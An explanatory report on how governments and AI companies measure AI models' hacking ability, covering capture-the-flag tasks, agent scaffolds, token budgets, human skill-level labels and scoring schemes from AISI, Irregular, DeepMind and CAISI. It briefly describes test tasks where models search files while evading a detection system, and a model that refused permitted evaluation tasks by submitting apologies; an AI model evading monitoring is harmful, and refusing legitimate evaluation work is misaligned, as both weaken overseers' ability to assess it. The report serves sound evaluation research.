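# Measuring AI cyber capabilities against human task difficulty

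## Hacking tests for AI and the human yardsticks used to grade them

Governments and AI companies test how well AI models can break into computer systems. Defenders can use this skill to find and fix security flaws, and criminals can use it to exploit them, so testers try to measure it before a model's release or soon after. Most tests are short hacking exercises. Evaluators sort the exercises by how much experience they think a person would need to complete them, from a technically minded beginner's to ten or more years in the field, and report how often a model succeeds at each level. The best-known scale of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

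Five terms from computer security come up often in this work. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, or in its setup, that lets someone do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is the input or code that makes use of such a flaw. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its machine-readable form, without the source code its programmers wrote. Web exploitation means attacking websites and the services behind them, for example by typing a command into a search box and getting the server to run it. A cryptographic attack recovers a secret from encrypted data, usually through a mistake in how someone used the cipher rather than by trying every key.

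### One task, from prompt to flag

The standard exercise is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a self-contained hacking problem in which the solver has to recover a hidden string of text called the flag. People play these competitively and publish their solutions. In the usual version, the player connects to a vulnerable server, exploits its weaknesses and returns the flag, as Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025).

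An invented example, much easier than most real ones, might have this prompt: "The night guard at the museum writes his notes in a code of his own. The latest is in the file note.txt. The flag's format is flag{...}." The solver opens the file and finds a single line, iodj{whd_dw_irxu}. The brackets and underscores look normal, so the code probably changes only the letters. The answer must begin with "flag", and the line begins with "iodj", where each letter is three places later in the alphabet than the matching letter in "flag". Moving every letter back three places gives flag{tea_at_four}. The solver submits this, and a small program completes the task by confirming that it matches the stored answer.

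A hard CTF has the same outline. The solver may face a reputable cipher used with a subtle error, or a compiled program with no source code, and may have to write several hundred lines of code. The instructions don't get much longer, though, and they leave the solver to find the flaw. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* gives two terse sample prompts, which AISI made up to show the style of its real ones. One consists of a cryptic hint and the format of the flag. The other mentions a remote machine, a service on it that the solver may interact with, and a file with that service's source code.

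Checking answers by string match takes little effort and needs no human judge, which is much of the reason evaluators like CTFs. AISI often has only a short time with a model before its release, so it needs tests that run automatically. But as Ghanem pointed out, the result is all or nothing. A solver who worked out the museum guard's code and then mistyped the answer would score the same as one who never opened the file.

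### How an AI model attempts it

A language model by itself only produces text. To attempt the museum task, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, instructions and memory so that it can act in steps. The model and its scaffold together form an agent.

In the transcript study, AISI put its agents in an isolated Linux machine with five tools: a command line, a Python interpreter, two programs for taking compiled software apart, and a tool for submitting the flag. The model receives general instructions and then the task. It writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. If the model produces text without a command, the scaffold inserts a stock prompt to continue. On the museum task, an agent might need three rounds (print the file, decode the line, submit). Most of AISI's transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages.

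The loop stops when the agent submits the right flag, when the conversation becomes too long for the model to process at once, or when the agent has used up its token budget. Tokens are the units in which models process text, each a short word or a piece of one. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt, which AISI set at 2.5 million in that study.

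The token budget affects the score considerably. AISI and the security company Irregular gave recent models much larger budgets than usual and, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, so tests with the old caps missed successes that an attacker could afford. AISI's *More compute, more capability* concludes that a model should be described by its scores across a range of budgets, and that if the score is still rising where the test stops, it is only a lower bound.

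Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. The transcript study covered 6,390 attempts, with ten attempts by each of nine models at each of 71 tasks. One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, typically by entering an apology into the tool meant for submitting flags. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A table of results alone would have listed the refusals as failures, but AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model was able to solve the tasks it had refused.

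### What a success rate measures

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next because its output is partly random, so evaluators run each task several times. The success rate for a difficulty level is the share of attempts that solve each task, averaged over the tasks at that level.

This differs from the chance of at least one success in several attempts. If a model solves a task 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, it fails five times in a row with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. It therefore succeeds at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time. For a success rate p and k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

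The independence assumption matters a lot here. If the model fails because it lacks one piece of knowledge, five attempts may be no better than one. An average success rate over many tasks is also not enough to calculate pass@k. A model that averages 30% might have a 30% chance of solving each task on every attempt, in which case it will solve about 83% of them within five tries. Or it might always solve 30% of the tasks and never solve the others, in which case its score after five tries is still 30%.

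AISI has published success rates counted in two ways. In the transcript study, the newest models solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. The charts in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, give average success rates over five runs. A trend drawn from the two would partly reflect the change in counting method. The chance of at least one success matters more for an attacker who can retry in private, while the average matters more for one whose first failed attempt sets off an alarm.

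### Who runs the tests, and how they have changed

AISI has run evaluations since November 2023 and had studied more than 30 leading systems by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. AISI's blog lists joint British and American tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026.

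Developers also test their own models. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), CVE-Bench and a simulated network. OpenAI and Anthropic also use test suites bought from Irregular, which has its own system, SOLVE, for scoring test difficulty.

The form of the tests has changed quickly. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes a progression from multiple-choice questions to hacking-competition problems, known as capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), and then to whole attack scenarios. Irregular sells the newest kind, so it has an interest in saying the older ones are no longer useful, but AISI describes much the same path. AISI first probed models in chat, which tests what they know about hacking. It then moved to CTFs, which test whether they can do some hacking, and later to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must chain many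 steps.

Ghanem acknowledged that most CTFs run only on Linux servers, their networks are tiny and flat, they contain few false trails, and hardly any include a defender watching for intruders. Designers leave out the tedious parts of a real break-in, such as mapping an unfamiliar network, because they make for a dull competition.

### Why evaluators want a human yardstick

A minister or a company's head of security who hears that a model scored 64% on a suite of 70 hacking tasks can't tell whether to worry, because the score depends on which tasks are in the suite. Adding 30 easy tasks that the model always solves would raise the score to about 75% without any change in the model.

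Suppose an evaluator tells a minister that a model can do apprentice-level work. This seems informative, because the minister can picture an apprentice, guess roughly how many people have that much training, and reason that anybody with access to the model now has such a person at their disposal. AISI says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of AI risks, and it has compared models with people in its public reporting almost from the start. In May 2024, before years-of-experience labels appeared in its reports, AISI (2024) wrote that publicly available models could solve simple CTFs meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level problems.

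Evaluators use three different human yardsticks, and the differences between them matter because people tend to hear all three as the same claim.

Years of experience is the yardstick used in headlines. An evaluator judges how much skill and experience a person would need for a task and assigns the task to that level. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a data analyst, who has technical training but knows little about security, as an example of the lowest level. The highest level is for tasks that require ten years or more of experience. The unit is easy to understand but imprecise, since a person can spend ten years managing firewalls and never reverse-engineer a program.

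Hours of expert time is a narrower measure. The evaluator determines how long a competent professional would take on each task, then calculates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a given reliability. For example, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from AISI, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the ones in the suite. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks, which gives those tasks a human baseline, meaning a measured human result on the same task. It relies on estimates for the rest and acknowledges that they could be too high or too low.

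A short task can easily require more experience than a long one. A specialist may take twenty minutes to spot an obscure flaw that a beginner would never see, while a long, dull job that needs no special knowledge may be within reach of any patient beginner.

The third yardstick is to give people and models the same tasks and compare their scores. AISI did this with people who had PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. AISI is therefore comparing measured scores when it reports that a model beats these experts, whereas it calls a hacking task "expert-level" based on a judgement about what the task demands.

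Hacking competitions provide data on human performance. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, used competitions in which AI teams played against human teams. The benchmark *Cybench* (2024) measures the difficulty of each problem by how long the first human team took to solve it in a past competition. Unaided, the models of that year solved only problems that had taken the first team 11 minutes or less, while the hardest problem had taken 24 hours and 54 minutes. These times are real measurements of human performance, but they reflect the fastest team on each problem rather than a typical one.

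Public contests provide what Ghanem called a free human baseline, but players post their solutions online, and these may end up in a model's training data. AISI therefore also commissions private tasks, for which it has to find people to provide the human baseline.

### The question behind the labels

Does solving a task labelled "expert" mean having an expert's ability?

Labelling a task "expert-level" implies that people with ten years' experience can solve it and people with two years' experience can't, but timing the veterans shows only that they can. Even if every label were right, a model that solves an expert-level task may lack other abilities an expert would have. When a person solves one, we can safely assume they can also do the easier tasks, choose a target, notice when something has gone wrong and recover, because people acquire these abilities together. Models acquire theirs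 differently, and AISI observes that they struggle with some things humans do quickly and easily do others that humans find hard. It also cautions that even expert-level CTFs test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real attack may take dozens of steps across several machines.

The labels can still be useful. A criminal group may already have people who can pick targets and move money, and lack only someone who can write the exploit. A model that can write it would be enough for that group, even if the model had none of an expert's other skills.

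## How evaluators assign tasks to human skill levels

An evaluator's skill label for a hacking task, such as "apprentice-level", is usually an expert's opinion. The opinion may well be right, but it helps to know who formed it, how, and whether a second expert would have agreed.

### AISI's four levels

These are AISI's definitions as of July 2026. The counts cover the 70 tasks, out of a full suite of 96, that AISI uses to compare new models with old ones.

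| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but limited cybersecurity experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The expert level has few tasks, so each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the expert success rate, compared with 4 points for each task at the apprentice level. One misjudged label therefore distorts the expert rate about three times as much as it would the apprentice rate.

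AISI gets its labels from specialists. For its half of the joint tests of OpenAI's o1, it used 47 challenges, 15 from public sources and 32 private, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that domain experts had assessed their difficulty. (US AISI was CAISI's name at the time.)

In the cyber chapter of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* and the post with the July 2026 definitions, AISI does not state how many experts rate each task, whether they work independently, or how often they agree. It would also help to know whether they have seen how earlier models did. A rater who knows that every model has failed a task may be tempted to move it up a level, which would make the next model's success look more impressive than it should.

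Disagreement between raters can change a model's success rate at a given skill level, even when the model solves the same tasks. Suppose a model always solves four of the eight expert tasks and never solves the other four, so its expert success rate is 50%. A second rater thinks two of the eight belong at practitioner level. If the model solves those two, its expert rate falls to two out of six, or 33%. If it fails them, the rate rises to four out of six, or 67%.

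Evaluators can get second opinions on task difficulty. In the American half of the o1 tests, specialists from the US institute, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency read transcripts of the model's attempts and commented on how hard and how realistic the *Cybench* tasks were. For its own suite, AISI could simply have two experts label every task separately, then publish the share of tasks on which they agreed.

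### Definitions that moved

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI put apprentice-level tasks at under one year of experience. By July 2026, the term meant roughly one to three years. The top level starts at ten years in both the December and July documents. However, the UK government's press release for the December report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the first expert-level success as a task "requiring up to 10 years of experience". On the July scale, someone with up to ten years of experience is a practitioner at most.

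The press release is probably just loosely worded, but the change in the definition of "apprentice" matters more. The December report's headline finding was that the best models could now complete apprentice-level tasks half the time. Readers then would have pictured someone in their first year on the job. Under the July definition, the same result would mean that the models matched someone with two or three years of experience, a considerably stronger claim.

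AISI picked its 70-task subset to allow comparisons over time, which suggests that it kept the tasks fixed and changed only the level descriptions. In that case, the success rates still form a consistent series, and only what they mean in human terms has changed. If AISI also moved tasks between levels, the rates are no longer comparable over time. "Limited cybersecurity experience" and "under one year" were hard to tell apart, and the new wording fixes that.

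Years in the field are an odd unit for skill. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, describes a workforce scale called SFIA, which has seven levels of responsibility and which employers can use to judge whether somebody is competent for a role. It emphasises practical skills and work experience rather than academic knowledge or time in the field alone. An evaluator who labels tasks in years is using the measure that SFIA is meant to avoid.

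### SOLVE: a score built from features of the task

Irregular has tried to make the expert's judgement more orderly. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* presents a questionnaire. A rater who knows the task and its solution answers a series of narrow questions about it, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The questions fall into four components:

- **Code analysis:** how readable the code is, how hard it is to understand, how much of it there is, and how many places an attacker could send input to.
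- **Vulnerability discovery:** how complicated the flaw is, how many different classes of bug are involved, and whether the flaw sits inside one function or arises between programs on different machines.
- **Exploit development:** how difficult the core of the exploit is, how many techniques it needs, and how much routine code it takes to deliver it.
- **Expert knowledge:** how much the solver has to know about a special field, such as cryptography, beyond what any security researcher knows.

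Each of the four components gets a score from 0 to 10, and Irregular combines the scores with a "smooth maximum", a function whose result stays close to its largest input. For example, a short program with an obvious flaw that can only be exploited with little-known mathematics might score 2, 2, 3 and 8. The average of 3.75 would make the task look easy, while the smooth maximum stays near 8. The higher score is more accurate because a solver who doesn't know the mathematics will fail, however easy the rest is.

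The final score falls into one of four bands. A newcomer to security research should be able to solve tasks that score below 4. Tasks from 4 to 6.9 require an experienced researcher, tasks from 7 to 8.9 require an expert, and tasks at 9 or above usually require top research skills.

Irregular checked SOLVE scores against human results from DownUnderCTF 2023, a competition that 2,073 teams entered. It scored 16 of the challenges and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in one measure that a linear fit to the other explains, where 1 is a perfect fit. SOLVE scores had an R² of 0.83 with the number of teams that solved each challenge and 0.72 with the time the first team took, both on logarithmic scales. The two human measures had an R² of 0.88 with each other, and Irregular doesn't expect any rating to exceed that.

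This is a good result for a method that needs no contestants, though 16 challenges is a small sample. Irregular chose the challenges itself and doesn't state whether its raters had seen the results, which had been available since 2023. It also says that SOLVE's predictions were comparable to those from the one-word difficulty label that the competition's own authors had given each challenge. The eleven questions don't seem to be much more accurate than that label, but they show where the difficulty lies and provide a common procedure for tasks from different sources.

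The competition also can't confirm the human skill levels attached to the bands. It shows that fewer teams solve a task with a score of 8 than one with a score of 5, but not whether experienced researchers can solve the easier task and only experts the harder one. Irregular acknowledges that someone still has to compare SOLVE scores with the performance of people of different backgrounds.

Irregular lists further weaknesses in SOLVE. Different experts may score the same task differently, and some scores conflict with the intuition of Irregular's researchers. The first version covers only tasks where the solver can see the code, and it leaves out forensics and simulated network attacks. It also can't rate a task that involves finding a new flaw in real software until somebody has found the flaw, because the rater has to know what the flaw is to judge how hard it is to find.

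### SOLVE+: scoring a whole operation

Because a real break-in takes more than finding and exploiting flaws, Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* adds four abilities to those two: gathering intelligence, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning the operation as a whole. Irregular divides the six into 21 narrower abilities and gives each a reference table that describes every score in a paragraph. For the scope of the search in intelligence gathering, a 0 means the task gives the solver the target's exact address, and a 10 means the target is well protected and actively resists being studied. A colleague reviews the scores before Irregular uses a new scenario.

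The rater splits a scenario into steps and scores five of the six abilities at each one (planning gets a single score for the whole operation). If the five scores are c₁ to c₅, then

step score = ln(exp(c₁) + exp(c₂) + exp(c₃) + exp(c₄) + exp(c₅) − 4).

Because exp grows quickly, the largest score dominates. A step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for staying hidden gets 3.2 overall, and a step with two abilities at 3.0 gets 3.7. An ability the step doesn't need scores 0 but still adds exp(0) = 1. The −4 offsets these additions, so a step that needs only one ability gets exactly that ability's score.

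The same formula combines the step scores into a scenario score, with the number of steps minus one in place of the 4. The rater then adds a fifth of the planning score, or at most two points.

Irregular tried this on a ten-step exercise in which MITRE, an American non-profit, imitates the methods of a Russian espionage group. The hardest step scored 3.4, so every step is within a newcomer's band. The whole exercise scored 5.4, which calls for an experienced researcher. Planning, which scored 4.2, accounts for about 0.8 points of the difference between those two scores, and adding up the steps accounts for the rest.

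The effect grows with length. Ten steps at 3.0 each combine to about 5.3 before planning is counted, and 58 such steps reach 7.0, the start of the expert band, although a newcomer could do any one of them. The higher score is partly justified, because a newcomer who gets each step right 90% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 35% of the time, and in a live network one mistake may end the attempt. But someone who can go back and repair mistakes needs patience more than expertise, and the total doesn't distinguish tasks that allow repairs from tasks that don't.

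Irregular gives the total score little weight. It warned in the earlier, shorter version of *Introducing SOLVE+* that this score "may be misleading" and recommended the separate ability scores instead. The newer version reports a step-by-step profile next to the total.

It also offers a bolder interpretation, that a model which completes an expert-level step gives its operator expert-level capability. This holds only for that step, and only if the step's skill label is right. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, which sets out the company's list of hacking abilities, deliberately omits some skills suited to assessing expert staff because it is meant to judge existing AI systems.

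### Reading a level off the curve

To describe a model's capability using these task labels, AISI mostly just reports a success rate for each of its four levels. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* reduces the results to one number, the model's capability level. The evaluator plots the success rate against difficulty, which usually gives a curve that starts near 100% and falls towards zero. The capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a threshold the evaluator chose in advance, such as 10%.

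The skill level assigned to a model can depend as much on the success threshold as on the model itself. Suppose a model solves every task at difficulty 2, 80% at difficulty 4, 30% at difficulty 6 and 5% at difficulty 8. Linear interpolation puts its success rate at 10% at difficulty 7.6 and 50% at difficulty 5.2. On the SOLVE bands, the model therefore matches an expert researcher under a 10% threshold but only an experienced one under a 50% threshold.

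A low success-rate threshold suits some purposes. A model with a 10% chance of success on each of 20 independent attempts will succeed at least once about 88% of the time, which may be enough for an attacker who can retry in private. But most people would expect someone at expert level to complete expert tasks more than 10% of the time. AISI's milestone for 2025, the first model to complete any expert-level task, amounts to a threshold just above zero.

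### DeepMind's 50 challenges

Other developers have used plainer categories that don't require anyone to estimate years of experience. OpenAI, for example, has sorted CTFs into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. These labels describe the intended competitors, but the difficulty of problems can vary widely within a level. Nearly everyone who enters a high-school contest may fail to solve its hardest problem, and a professional contest may open with an easy one.

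*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes 50 new challenges at four difficulty levels. Strawman tasks only test whether a model can follow simple instructions. Easy tasks involve a common flaw that isn't well hidden, and a security practitioner with limited experience should be able to solve them. Medium tasks take several steps, such as exploiting two flaws together. Hard tasks combine different kinds of insight with substantial programming, and can be difficult for experienced practitioners.

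The levels came from expert judgement and comparison with public tasks of known difficulty. The definitions of Easy and Hard refer to people, while the definition of Medium refers only to the structure of the task. In discussing their results, however, Rodriguez and colleagues treated all three as human skill levels, calling the Easy tasks apprentice-level and describing the Medium and Hard ones as requiring a practitioner or an expert.

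The model tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, is long out of date, but its results are still useful for checking the difficulty labels. It solved both Strawman tasks, 6 of 8 Easy, 4 of 28 Medium and none of 12 Hard. The share of tasks solved fell with each level, which is some evidence that the experts had the order roughly right.

Success rates on individual tasks did not always fall as difficulty rose. The model solved one Medium task on 66% of its attempts, more often than any of the Easy tasks for which Rodriguez and colleagues listed a rate (40% to 50%). That task involved a publicly known flaw, so the model's training data may have included a description of it, although they didn't test this. Their list of successes also includes a Hard task solved 10% of the time, which contradicts their total of zero Hard tasks solved.

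Several of the challenges are variants of one another. In one pair, the model had to search a large set of files without setting off a simple detection system. When the model could see how the detection worked, experts rated the task Easy and the model succeeded half the time. Without that information, they rated it Medium and the model succeeded 5% of the time. A second pair used a more sophisticated detector. Experts rated the task Medium with the information and Hard without it, but the model succeeded 10% of the time on both. For this model, the missing information apparently made the task harder only with the simple detector.

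### CAISI's scale, which uses no human labels

CAISI estimates task difficulty from results rather than expert opinion. Its method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory uses a table of which pupils answered which questions correctly to estimate each question's difficulty and each pupil's ability together. A question that nearly everyone gets right is easy, and a pupil who correctly answers questions that others get wrong is strong.

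The appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula. Each model i has a capability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task when its capability (θ) equals the task's difficulty (δ). The chance approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty and zero as it falls below. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit a table of models' task scores, so evaluators don't have to guess how experienced a person would need to be to complete each task.

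CAISI publishes capability in points. As in chess ratings, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by 10, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A gain of D points multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400), so a gain of 200 points multiplies them by the square root of 10, or about 3.16. If a model used to solve a task half the time, its odds rise from 1 to 3.16, and its success rate rises to 3.16/4.16, or about 76%. The same gain raises a 10% success rate to about 26% and a 90% success rate to about 97%.

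This method lets CAISI compare models that haven't attempted the same tasks. The hacking ratings draw on two current benchmarks, CTF-Archive and ExploitBench, and on older tests such as *Cybench*. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult problems from a teaching platform at Arizona State University, and ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. When CAISI had run DeepSeek V4 Pro on only part of a CTF-Archive test set, it used the fitted formula to estimate the score for the whole set.

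The method reduces hacking skill to one number, which hides differences in which tasks models can solve. If two models attempt the same tasks once each, the formula rates them only by how many they solve. A model that solves the 20 easiest of 40 tasks gets the same rating as one that fails half of those but solves ten of the hardest, although the second would probably interest a security officer much more. CAISI chose this version of the theory because it was simple and predicted results well, and it may be enough for ranking models.

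A rating also depends on which tasks went into it. CAISI and AISI had only ExploitBench results when they rated Kimi K3, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model a wider margin of error than the others. The margin reflects the small number of tasks, but it can't reflect whether Kimi K3 is better or worse at, say, cryptography than at writing exploits, because the formula doesn't account for such a difference.

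The greater limitation is that the scale doesn't include human performance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and AISI reached the same conclusion using its own tasks, which it labels by human skill level. The agreement between two different sets of tests is reassuring, but it concerns only how the models compare with each other. The tests would still agree if every one of AISI's labels were a level too high.

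### Tedious tasks and rare knowledge

Rating tasks by years of experience and rating them by hours to complete give different results for tasks that are long and dull or short and obscure, and the other schemes have trouble with these tasks too. In one hypothetical task, a simple flaw sits somewhere in 50,000 lines of dull code, and any trainee who reads all of it will recognise the flaw. In another, a 30-line program uses an obscure cipher, and a single old paper explains how to break it. The few people who know the paper will finish in ten minutes, and hardly anyone else will finish at all.

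A rater who judges skill by years of experience would probably place a long but simple task at apprentice level, but might reasonably rate it higher because few apprentices would finish it. SOLVE could well give that task the same score as one that requires expert knowledge, since both code length and expertise raise the score. In SOLVE+, Irregular scores the breadth and depth of the demand on each ability, then projects both onto a single scale, so it combines the two kinds of difficulty by design.

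Both tasks may be easier for a language model than for a person, because a model doesn't get bored and may have been trained on the paper. They would then rightly get low ratings on CAISI's scale, which describes difficulty for models. That difficulty also depends on the token budget. CAISI sets one for its CTF-Archive problems, and a model that runs out of tokens halfway through the 50,000 lines will fail.

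Models also struggle with some things that people hardly notice. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of DeepMind's challenges in evading detection but only 6.25% of those in exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that this was partly because the evasion tasks didn't usually require a long run of commands without a syntax error. The model repeatedly used tool options that didn't exist. An expert rating a task's difficulty would hardly have counted such errors, because a person who mistypes an option looks it up and carries on.

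Irregular intended its original SOLVE score to describe the task alone, regardless of who attempted it. But it acknowledged that it was unclear, even in theory, whether difficulty is similar for people and models, and that the two might eventually need separate scores. SOLVE+ scores difficulty for humans, because Irregular considers difficulty for models a less established concept. CAISI instead scores difficulty for models. Converting between the two scales would require results from people on the same tasks. AISI has timed experts on some of its own tasks and considers such measurements more objective than the alternatives.

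## Success rates by skill level since 2023

AISI has scored models against its skill levels since 2023, and success rates have climbed steeply. In late 2023, the best models completed apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. That rose to just over 10% in early 2024 and to 50% by the time AISI published its trends report in December 2025. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

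AISI changed its methods while the models improved. It added tasks, counted successes in different ways, and let models process twenty times as much text in some tests as in others. Some of the rise in success rates comes from these changes, and a few of the published figures can't be compared without correcting for them.

### Apprentice tasks from 2023 to 2025

Two joint British and American tests help fill the long gap in the apprentice series. In November 2024, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36% of AISI's apprentice tasks, compared with 29% for the previous version and none for GPT-4o, according to US AISI (2024). A month later, OpenAI's o1 also solved 36%, but the best model tested alongside it solved 46%, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

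| Date | Best apprentice-level result | How AISI counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Under 9% | Average over attempts |
| Early 2024 | Just over 10% | Average over attempts |
| November 2024 | 36% | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts |
| December 2024 | 46% | Not given in the summary |
| December 2025 | 50% | Average over attempts |

The change in counting could by itself produce the table's apparent leap in 2024 and near standstill in 2025. The 36% for November 2024 means that the model solved five of the 14 apprentice tasks at least once in ten attempts. Its average success rate was therefore somewhere between 3.6%, if it solved each of the five only once (5 successes in 140 attempts), and 36%, if it solved them on every attempt. Because that range is so wide, the models may have made most of their progress in either year.

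With so few tasks, small differences between models mean little. The upgraded Sonnet led its predecessor by one task. On *Cybench*, which US AISI used for its half of the test, the upgraded model solved 13 of 40 problems and the best of the other models solved 14, based on the percentages in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. One more or one fewer success would have changed the upgraded model's rank on either suite.

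The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but warned that a version better adapted to tools might do better. The 46% figure also doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 14 (six would be 43% and seven would be 50%), so AISI may have changed the set of tasks or its counting method between November and December.

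The November 2024 report defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience, the same range AISI used in July 2026. The "under one year" definition from December 2025 therefore looks like a departure from AISI's usual scale.

AISI's trend charts show the best score any model has achieved so far. This line can never fall, and it slightly overstates the true success rate because the top score is often partly due to luck. For example, if ten models all have a true success rate of 50% and chance moves each measured score by about 5 points (one standard deviation), the highest of the ten scores will average nearly 58%.

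The success rates in Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* avoid this bias because Irregular averages over the most capable models of each period and keeps the tasks in each difficulty tier fixed. Irregular found steady improvement on easy and medium tasks over 18 months. Success on its hard tier later rose from near zero to roughly 60%, according to AISI. This is fairly good evidence that the improvement isn't limited to AISI's suite, although the two sets of tasks aren't fully independent, since Irregular helped build AISI's more advanced tasks.

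### Expert tasks since April 2025

AISI's advanced tasks involve reverse engineering, writing exploits for several kinds of memory flaw, attacking cryptography and unpacking disguised malware. Mythos Preview's 73% success rate on expert tasks is an average over five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

The zero success rate on expert tasks before April 2025 may be based on very few tasks. Of the 47 tasks that AISI used in late 2024, 29 were for technical non-experts and 14 for apprentices, which leaves at most four at the practitioner and expert levels combined. Every model failed at least three of those. AISI may also have tested older models on expert tasks it wrote later, which would make the zero stronger evidence.

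The older models probably also had a much smaller token budget, since they had 2.5 million tokens per attempt in AISI's charts for the two lower levels. But the budget can't explain most of the rise. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on the six longest tasks in its suite, each of which it expects to take a human expert at least eight hours. The model completed all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens.

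Other models soon came close to Mythos Preview on the expert tasks. AISI's results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published with the model on 23 April, and in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a news report on AISI's own later comparison. The first column below combines the system card's results with AISI's April figure for Mythos Preview.

| Model | Earlier success rate | Success rate in the later comparison | Tasks solved at least once in five attempts |
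|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 71.4% | 90.5% ± 12.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 73% | 68.6% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% ± 19.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% ± 19.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 48.6% | – |

The system card doesn't give the number of expert tasks, but the percentages fit 21 tasks with five attempts at each, or 105 attempts in all. On that assumption, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 70 attempts in the earlier results and GPT-5.4 on 55, and GPT-5.5 solved 19 of the 21 tasks at least once. The error margins fit as well. For GPT-5.4's 71.4%, the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval with 21 tasks gives

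1.96 × √(0.714 × 0.286 / 20) ≈ 0.198,

or 19.8 percentage points, the same as the margin in the card.

These margins are calculated as if the 21 tasks were a random sample of all the expert-level tasks AISI might have written. They are wide because there are few tasks, and more attempts at the same tasks would narrow the margins only a little. They also don't account for mislabeled tasks.

By this calculation, GPT-5.5's success rate could be from about 51% to 83%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 72%. The ranges overlap, but both models attempted the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task would distinguish the models better than comparing the ranges.

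GPT-5.5 solved four more tasks than GPT-5.4 but was no more reliable, on average, at the tasks it could solve. GPT-5.4 solved 15 tasks at least once and succeeded on 55 of its 75 attempts at them (73%), while GPT-5.5 solved 19 and succeeded on 70 of 95 (74%). GPT-5.5 failed all five attempts at each of two other tasks. That would be very unlikely if it had a 67% chance at every task, so it probably could not solve those two at this budget.

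OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-5.5 close to the launch version and another that refused fewer hacking requests. The scores therefore better reflect what the model can do than what a ChatGPT user could get from it. CAISI's specialists tried the model by hand on tasks such as finding flaws and choosing targets, and saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model.

### Why Mythos Preview has two scores

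Mythos Preview's success rate on expert-level tasks was 73% in AISI's April post and 68.6% in the comparison that followed within weeks. Neither the post nor The Decoder's report explains the difference.

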